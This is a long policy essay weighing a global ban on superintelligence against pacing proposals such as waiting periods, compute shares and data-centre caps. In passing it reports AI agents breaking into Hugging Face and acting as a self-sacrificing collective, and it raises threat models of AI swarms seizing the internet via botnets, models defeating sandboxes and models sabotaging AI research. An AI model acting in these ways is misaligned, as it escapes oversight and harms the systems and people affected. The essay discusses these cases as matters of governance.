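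Those warnings are awkward for the companies, but the plaintiffs still have to show that developing a model is an unfair business practice. Judges may also be reluctant to settle a question that Congress and the state legislature are debating. If the suit succeeded, it would stop several leading American companies but no Chinese ones, and supporters of a global ban consider a halt in one country inadequate. The suit is more likely to expose internal documents about risk, if it gets far enough for the court to order their disclosure.

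### Can political will change quickly?

There is a strong case that governments currently lack the political will for a ban. The American government rejects global rules, the British government rejects a national ban, and China asks for coordination without proposing a limit on capabilities. Cappelletti wrote in September that the Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but most of them have not endorsed a ban and Trump could veto one.

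Diplomacy is also slow. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding (The Science Diplomat, "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", November 2026). At that pace, a treaty on superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

Governments have sometimes moved much faster after a shock. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Countries agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987.

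Each of these cases had an advantage that AI lacks so far. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the leaders had drafts to return to. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases. Reagan and Gorbachev knew the value of the missiles they gave up, while under a ban on superintelligence the leading country would have to give up something whose value nobody has measured.

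Positions on AI have nevertheless shifted within months. In September, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax." In early November, he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails, provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed...", November 2026). In Shenzhen, he then opposed "robust regulation," so the shift was small and inconsistent. His administration's actions changed more than his language did. Within a single summer, it went from opposing most AI regulation to controlling individual releases.

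A frightening incident might not help, because it can make AI look more valuable as well as more dangerous. Suppose an attack by a rogue AI convinced leaders that the risk of disaster was 12% instead of 5%, but also that the gain from winning the race and the loss from losing it were twice as large. A country racing alone would then expect 20 × 0.88 − 12 = +5.6, so it would still race. With the original model's gains and losses, a 12% risk would have been enough to make it prefer a mutual halt.

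The attack on Hugging Face was a modest test of how governments respond. Within three months, it had contributed to a declaration by 22 countries, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, but no government had accepted a binding limit on its own developers' capabilities. This suggests that governments will readily agree to talk and share information, but that a ban would require a much larger shock or a real change in how the US and Chinese governments estimate the risk.

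Some events in 2027 would help settle the disagreement. It would be evidence that political will can change quickly if the two governments defined reportable incidents and then reported an embarrassing one, let each other's experts test a way of monitoring data centres, or put a capability limit on the G20 agenda. It would be stronger evidence if either government restrained a leading company in exchange for the other doing the same. If the two countries suspend their dialogue whenever they quarrel over chips, or if a more harmful incident produces only another declaration, the sceptics are probably right.

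## What would a ban cost, and could it backfire?

Even if governments agreed on a ban and could verify compliance, it might do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. Critics add that resuming development after a ban could be more dangerous than never having stopped.

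### Lost cures

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher better known for warning about AI, makes the most detailed case against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing.

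He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

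This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

Most supporters of a ban want to delay superintelligence rather than give it up forever. Bostrom therefore also assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

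| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays are rare in this model because fast research finishes early and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. The results also depend on how much people value later years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years.

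### How much safety must a year's delay buy?

The same model gives a simple test for one more year of waiting. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and m the chance that an average person dies in the coming year. Waiting costs that person m × (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years, because someone whom the launch would have killed anyway loses nothing by dying first. In return the person gets one more year of ordinary life and a safer launch. Waiting is worthwhile if

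fall in p > m × (1 − p) − 1/1,400

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m, at 2.5%, the constant rate that would give people 40 more years of life on average. But 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today will die decades from now. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

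For anyone who also counts future generations, the deaths during a delay matter much less than the chance of losing the whole future. The main risk of waiting is then that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. If that risk is b per year and a safe superintelligence would remove it, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers p by more than b × (1 − p). The table uses a hypothetical b of 0.1%.

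| Who counts | Fall needed if p is 5% | If p is 20% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% dying each year | 2.3 points | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| People now alive, 0.8% dying each year | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Future generations too | 0.1 points | 0.08 points | 0.05 points |

If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the lower death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to about a decade.

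However, it does not justify every long ban. A ten-year ban would have to cut a 20% risk to about 14% to benefit the people now alive. Over the thirty years that Yudkowsky guessed safety research might take, about a fifth of them would die, and more as the population ages. A ban that long would have to remove almost all of a 20% risk. If the risk were 50%, the same ban would have to cut it to 39%.

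People differ widely from these averages. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year and loses almost nothing by waiting. For a patient with a 10% chance, waiting would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI by nearly 8 percentage points. As Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor therefore have the most to gain from an early launch.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's decision to leave future generations out of his paper. He recalls that Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives. By that measure, an even smaller reduction in risk would justify a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths. Bostrom says that he left this view for later work and that his paper does not by itself support any policy.

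Counting future generations does not justify waiting for perfect safety either. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily deploying AGI with a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity once the model included other dangers.

Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for a thousand years of life, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. That seems reasonable, but a ban also imposes a risk of death on people who may not have agreed to it, so its supporters should also have to justify that risk to the seriously ill.

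Medicine would still advance during a ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, would let people keep applying narrow AI to biology and medicine during a moratorium, and allow more uses as understanding improved. Existing general models would also keep spreading through the economy. One commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum essay, expects economic growth above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027.

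By improving medicine, narrow AI could even reduce the number of deaths from a long ban. Bostrom calculates that if medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, people would face a lower risk of death over a fifty-year wait than they now face over ten years. Governments that sign a ban should therefore spend heavily on medical research. But nobody knows whether narrow AI can provide most of the benefits he hopes for from superintelligence, so even a well-drafted ban would lead to some additional deaths if it were effective.

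### Would progress jump when the ban ended?

During a ban, chips and training methods could keep improving while developers were not allowed to use them for larger models. Researchers call this unused capability an overhang. When the ban ended, developers could use it all at once, and AI could advance suddenly, leaving little time to notice and correct failures.

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) made this a central objection to the pauses campaigners were then proposing. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years, so AI hardware would become 16 times as cost-effective during a ten-year pause. She conceded that governments could lift a pause gradually, but expected the computing power developers could legally use to grow faster than normal even then.

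The size of the overhang depends on what the ban covers. If the efficiency of training methods also tripled each year, it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, or nearly a million-fold combined with the better hardware. If limits on research held efficiency gains to 12% a year, the combined growth would be about 50-fold. The MIRI draft restricts both AI methods and chip design, so it would leave a much smaller overhang than a ban on large training runs alone, though factories could still make more chips of existing designs.

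There is little historical evidence that a technology jumps suddenly after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases of overhang, in which a technology leapt forward after a pause because its main input had kept improving, and concluded that there were none. A LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, turned up one possible exception. Between the world wars, treaties limited the great powers' fleets, and the US Navy's tonnage later rose in a way that looks like an overhang. The Italian navy may fit too, but the other great powers' navies do not. The Americans were also rearming for a world war, so the end of the limits was not the only cause.

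*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that even if AI progress caught up completely after a ban ended, the ban would still have gained time. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in three years without a ban. If a ban lasted ten years and superintelligence followed one year later, people would have eight extra years to prepare.

Faster progress after a pause might even reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), separates the danger of having a risky model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. In its example, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts over 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A one-year pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research makes no progress, because developers later pass through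 the most dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because a more dangerous model is in use during the pause.

But this result assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed, and people who worry about overhang deny that. If rushing makes each step riskier, the early pause could do harm.

Unused chips also weaken an agreement while it is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power doubles every six months. A rival that starts the pause six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated immediately, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months, or after 32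 if monitoring costs half as much.

These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a ban should limit the number of new chips as well as their use. That would shrink the overhang and allow more time, but it would also leave fewer chips for the ordinary AI services that a ban is supposed to spare.

### Who would carry on?

A halt that covers only some developers tends to stop the careful ones. The Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* notes that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries that have not paused, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories to rent chips abroad. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that stops alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

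A rule can have a similar effect inside a company. GovAI reports that Anthropic's earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A ban that relied on developers' own capability tests would give all of them a reason to test badly. Independent testers and a compute limit would reduce that incentive.

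This is a strong argument against stopping alone, and supporters of a global ban use it themselves. It is much weaker against an agreement that covers every major developer, because careful developers would then not give careless ones an advantage by stopping. The remaining problem is secret projects. Their staff would have agreed to do work that breaks a treaty, and outsiders would have no chance to criticise their safety measures.

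A national security exemption would create the same problem legally. Bostrom warns that it would push AI work from civilian companies to the military, where there would be more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. An agreement can formally exclude such exemptions, though governments would find them tempting.

### Can safety research advance without stronger models?

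Belrose argues that alignment researchers need to try an idea on a model, see what goes wrong and try again. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker systems. She treats the years before GPT-3 (2020) as a natural experiment, since researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. In her view, they produced mostly theory that turned out irrelevant or misleading, and MIRI later admitted that its efforts had failed.

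Her essay also claimed that GPT-4 could hardly be much better aligned. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 supports her view that stronger models reveal new problems, but not her optimism about solving them. It also weakens the objection to a ban that starts now, because researchers would have models to study that reveal far more than those they had in 2023. They have not yet explained or fixed much of what these newer models do.

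Bostrom makes a newer version of the objection. He expects a "safety windfall" when developers first have a system capable enough to become superintelligence but have not yet released it widely, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. A pause would therefore be most useful late in development, and pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again.

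Whether to stop early or late depends on how much of today's research will still apply to later models. Gan also models a one-year pause in which the freed research computing goes to safety work:

| What happens to safety research | Best time to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe, down from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| All knowledge carries over to stronger models | At once | 15% |
| Half carries over | After 2 months | 31% |
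| Half carries over, and research becomes three times as productive | After 9 months | 27% |

In this example, a long wait before pausing helps only if early knowledge fades and stronger models make safety research more productive. Even then, pausing immediately would have cut the chance to 30%, only three percentage points worse than waiting. These numbers come from one group's judgements about AI risk, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

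Supporters of a ban see uncertainty about where the danger begins as another reason to stop early. Scher and colleagues also doubt that developers can rely on AI to do alignment research. An early system may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and a more capable one is more dangerous. It might also be misaligned, in which case its developers would have to get useful work from a system they could not trust.

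Careful drafting could protect a lot of safety research. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations and would also permit experiments that stay under its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. At about 10 operations per parameter per token, that limit allows reinforcement learning on about 25 billion tokens with the largest Llama 3 model. This is enough for many experiments, although Meta's fine-tuning of the model used nearly four times as much computation.

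However a ban is drafted, researchers cannot study the next generation of models unless somebody is allowed to build it. Any real halt therefore slows the research that depends on stronger models, and during a long one researchers may eventually learn most of what they can from the existing models.

### Who would control the controllers?

The body enforcing a ban would decide who could run large computers and what scientists could publish. Belrose thinks the institutions needed for a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny so much that even a successful pause would do more harm than good.

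Scher and colleagues reply that having no ban would be worse. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the superintelligence obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would give governments time to decide who should have that power. Scher and colleagues also point out that states already spy on people, inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret.

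The comparison is fair only if development would otherwise continue with little regulation. A country could instead require independent oversight of the companies, which would reduce the concentration of power without a worldwide system for watching researchers. A ban also would not stop a dictator from using existing AI for surveillance.

Even without a dictatorship, officials could abuse their power to enforce a ban. An official could delay a critic's permit to train a model, classify a rival company's method as banned research, or pass on trade secrets that inspectors had seen. Scher and colleagues suggest that several countries share control and that the rules keep each power narrow and its use visible. It would also help to give applicants the right to written reasons, a decision by a fixed date, and an appeal to a court that the enforcement body doesn't control.

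These protections work best while the ban covers a few thousand data centres. Unless the ban stops nearly all progress in training methods, inspectors will have to watch smaller sites and more people as those methods improve, making even a well-drafted ban more intrusive.

### How would it end?

Some halts in scientific research have ended quickly. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and within two years the American government had replaced the moratorium with safety rules. In 2014 the government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017 under a new review process. In both cases officials could write rules that most of the scientists involved considered adequate, but nobody has yet written such rules for superintelligence.

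A temporary ban could become permanent by default. Bostrom compares ending it to getting into cold water, since there is always a reason to wait another day. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they would lose little by waiting. Competition from rival developers would normally end such hesitation, but a global ban would remove that competition. Belrose expects the decision about lifting the ban to turn into a culture war that has little to do with the state of safety research.

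A halt is more likely to become permanent if the conditions for ending it are vague. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would end the halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that development will not cause catastrophe. Scher and colleagues are more specific about alignment, but they also list strong controls on misuse and add that leaders may want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states. Each condition is sensible, but requiring all of them could make the halt last forever. If five independent conditions each had an 80% chance of being met within thirty years, the chance of meeting all five in that time would be only 33%.

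The evidence will also be imperfect. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three such tests in a row less than 1% of the time, but one with a 20% risk would pass all three 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Tests like these can keep a terrible system from being launched, but a system that passes may still carry substantial risk. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

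Whether a ban continues or expires by default matters as much as the evidence. If lifting it requires every member of a council to agree, one government can make it permanent. Requiring unanimity to renew it would instead let one government end it before anyone is ready. A reasonable compromise is to keep the ban in force but require scientists from several countries to publish a judgement on fixed dates. A favourable judgement would allow one larger training run under inspection, and the results would inform the next decision. If each stage allowed ten times as much computation and took two years, the limit would rise from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP over six years, which would also spread out the overhang.

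Governments may not get to choose when a ban ends. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If they abandoned it, they would restart development in a hurry, with less evidence of safety than the agreement required. Members should settle beforehand how they would respond, such as by working together in one inspected project, because they would have little time to negotiate in a crisis.

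## Could development be slowed instead of banned?

Pacing development would let companies keep training and studying new models, so it would avoid some of the largest drawbacks of a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Two months later, the head of one of those companies took up the idea.

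### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

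Amodei sees little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

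His plan had three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

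1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company and check its safety practices.
4. A speed limit keeps recursive self-improvement from running without human intervention or understanding.
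5. The government paces the frontier itself.

To pace development, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland instead prefers capping the compute that companies use for AI research.

The second principle extends Anthropic's June testing proposal so that the government could block dangerous training and internal use as well as releases. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

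The speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This power would fit well with the draft SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth.

Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the extra time had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

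The waiting period limits the use of AI in AI research, which is a change of approach. In September, Amodei preferred capability "checkpoints", according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. For example, a model that could defeat common sandboxes would need certified alignment properties before release. Amodei thought companies could more easily game limits on the ingredients of progress, such as training compute or the use of AI in AI research.

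### Who sets the pace?

Sam Altman replied on the day of the September essay, agreeing on the need for pacing and saying that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also in favour. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells more chips when AI companies expand faster, had disagreed two days earlier.

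Agreeing in principle cost the companies little. Altman's reply committed OpenAI to evaluators but not to any particular speed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

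Amodei's second essay answers part of this by proposing that the law require evaluators. A company that wanted lenient rules would also normally want federal law to override state law and protect it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. But the 14-day wait supports Karpf's suspicion, because Anthropic recommends a legal wait at least four times as long as the one it has accepted for itself, and it chose the shorter wait in the same month it listed its shares.

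### How much does a fixed wait slow progress?

Suppose a company needs *g* days to build each generation of models when it can use the newest one for research from the first day. If it must wait *w* days before using each new model this way, and makes no progress during the wait, each generation takes *g* + *w* days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. The 14-day waits would then give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 more days.

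In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the newest model makes research *s* times as fast as the previous one does, a wait of *w* days still produces *w*/*s* days' worth of progress. Each generation then takes

*g* + *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

The table compares no progress during the wait with progress at half speed (*s* = 2). When generations are short and the wait is long, the company has to use models two or more generations old. The last column accounts for this by treating each of these models as half as useful as its successor.

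| Days per generation without a wait | 14-day wait, no progress | 14-day wait, half speed | 90-day wait, no progress | 90-day wait, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 | 187 | 270 | 225 |
| 90 | 104 | 97 | 180 | 135 |
| 30 | 44 | 37 | 120 | 70 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 100 | 43 |

A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by only 4–8%, but a ten-day generation by 70–140%. A fixed wait therefore slows development only slightly while new generations take months, but much more if they start to arrive every few weeks, when people would most need the time.

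Even a slowdown to half speed probably overstates the present effect. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so the company would progress at roughly half speed with no AI help at all. If each new model makes research only 25% faster than its predecessor did, a 14-day wait sets research back less than three days per generation, and a 90-day wait sets it back 18 days.

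Lifland reports estimates from a more detailed model of AI progress. The figures are medians, and the uncertainty around them is large.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods.

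By these estimates, the legal wait Amodei recommends would provide at most five months of the extra year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from blocking models whose safety lags behind.

The estimates also assume that every small improvement triggers a new wait, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release 20 updates, each 5% better than the last on some measure, and end up with a model 2.7 times as good without any single update counting as significant. The law should measure the total gain since the last model that completed its wait.

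### Other limits on American companies

*How to pace the US frontier*, from Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, suggests four further options. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training.

Another option is to divide each company's compute. For example, at least 70% would serve customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then help its competitors just as much.

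A fixed share of compute restricts capabilities research less as companies buy more chips. If the rule cut a company's compute for capabilities research to a tenth of its former amount, and the company's total compute tripled every year, the research would regain its former compute in about two years. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

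An alternative to compute shares is to have companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This wait is at least three times as long as Amodei's. The public would probably get each model before the company used it on research, and a model capable of sabotaging that research would get the chance later. The wait would also slow AI most if self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be have less reason to object.

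The last option limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that risk to stay below a ceiling such as 1% a month. A company could then move faster if it made its models safer. But three companies at 1% a month each would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this ceiling is enormously high. It chose the figure because, in its example, full-speed development carries a 75% risk and the United States cannot slow down further without losing its lead over China.

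The group called a well-run version of this system ideal, but Lifland now argues that it is the wrong way to pace AI at present because companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could also use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked, whereas compute shares would treat every frontier company alike.

### Agreements with China

Amodei's September essay describes four possible agreements with Beijing, from the easiest to the hardest. Parekh summarises his view of each:

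| Agreement | Prospects, according to Amodei |
|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Just on the edge of possible |
| Full pause | Unlikely any time soon |

His model for the speed limit is SALT, the 1970s talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles.

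Without such a deal, Amodei would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China. If they slowed further, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps give Beijing military dominance over democracies. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment.

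If the lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would cover two 90-day waits or twelve 14-day waits, assuming no progress during them. It would probably cover more because, as the AI Futures Project points out, slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

Amodei wants to widen the US lead over China by keeping advanced chips from it and cracking down on smuggling and distillation. A wider lead would let the United States slow its own development more, but pursuing it could make a treaty harder to get. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China to obtain a mutual agreement. Chip controls could serve that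 purpose only if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for a deal, and Amodei wants to keep them in place.

Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a blunter agreement, in which the United States and China would negotiate a cap on the power capacity, in gigawatts, of the new data centres they build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends so heavily on added capacity that even a coarse limit would significantly delay it.

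At about 1 kilowatt per chip, 1 gigawatt powers a million H100s, which could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a month. A cap that applied only to new data centres would therefore leave companies with plenty of compute for research, and they could replace old chips with more efficient ones. If operations per watt rose by 40% a year, the same electricity would support nearly four times as much computation after four years. The agreement would also have to limit chips, or lower the cap as chips became more efficient.

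A treaty could instead require a licence for large training runs, such as those above Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25 FLOP. This would amount to a ban if the licensing authority never granted one, but the authority could control the pace of development by approving somewhat larger runs each year.

Licensing compute alone would slow AI less than it seems to, because training methods would still improve. Suppose the authority let the largest training run double in size each year instead of quadrupling. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, and a tenfold increase would take about 15 months instead of 11.

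| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | 14 days before the model helps improve later ones | Anthropic, with outside evaluators |
| Legal wait | A company trains a significantly more capable frontier model | 60 to 90 days at first | A US agency |
| Compute shares | A company develops frontier models | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside the company |
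| Older models only | A company uses AI for AI research | Models at least nine months old | Auditors inside the company |
| Risk ceiling | Assessors estimate a company's risk | For example, 1% a month | The US government |
| Data-centre cap | Either country builds new data centres | A negotiated number of gigawatts | The United States and China |
| Training licences | A run exceeds 10^25 FLOP | The size the authority approves | An international authority |
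| Pause, then negotiate | None; it starts as soon as possible | No AI research and development | The US government, then a treaty body |

### Slow down first, or stop first?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

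Whether a pause is feasible depends on who has to take part. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make its own companies pace development today with essentially no further preparation. A worldwide pause is much harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Amodei is therefore right about a global pause for now, but the United States could impose a national one.

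Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause would buy time and show China that Washington was serious. The talks would aim for either Plan A, the group's own design for an internationally coordinated slowdown, or Plan S, MIRI's draft treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group's fallback is Plan B, in which American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing while the government tried to slow China down.

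The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States could achieve this. Lifland's group thinks the work would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research, and that the American lead is far too short. If the work took ten years and the lead were six months, slowing down without losing the lead would provide a twentieth of the time needed.

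But even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than a six-month lead. Unless export controls greatly widened that lead, Amodei would need an international agreement too. The strongest part of Lifland's case therefore does not depend on his pessimism about alignment.

A country that paused first would lose some of its lead during the talks. Six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty that neither government has yet proposed. A pause could reassure a Chinese government that also feared a disaster, but if it thought the danger was small, it would have a strong incentive to prolong the talks and catch up.

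Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not anyone follows, because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but after the second he revised that to 85 km/h. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's effort to lead by example also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

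Häggström is right that 14 days is almost useless as protection. His case for a company stopping on its own is weaker, because it depends on whether the shock of a leading company closing its research would change what rivals and governments were willing to do. Nobody can predict that from past events, because no company in Anthropic's position has tried it.

### Is a speed limit easier to verify than a ban?

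A data-centre cap would be the easiest of these limits to check. Satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10 megawatts or more if nobody hides them, and a violation large enough to matter would be many times that size.

A waiting period is much harder to check from outside. An inspector would need to know which model was used for each piece of work, and if a researcher uses a forbidden model for an afternoon, the only trace is in the company's own records.

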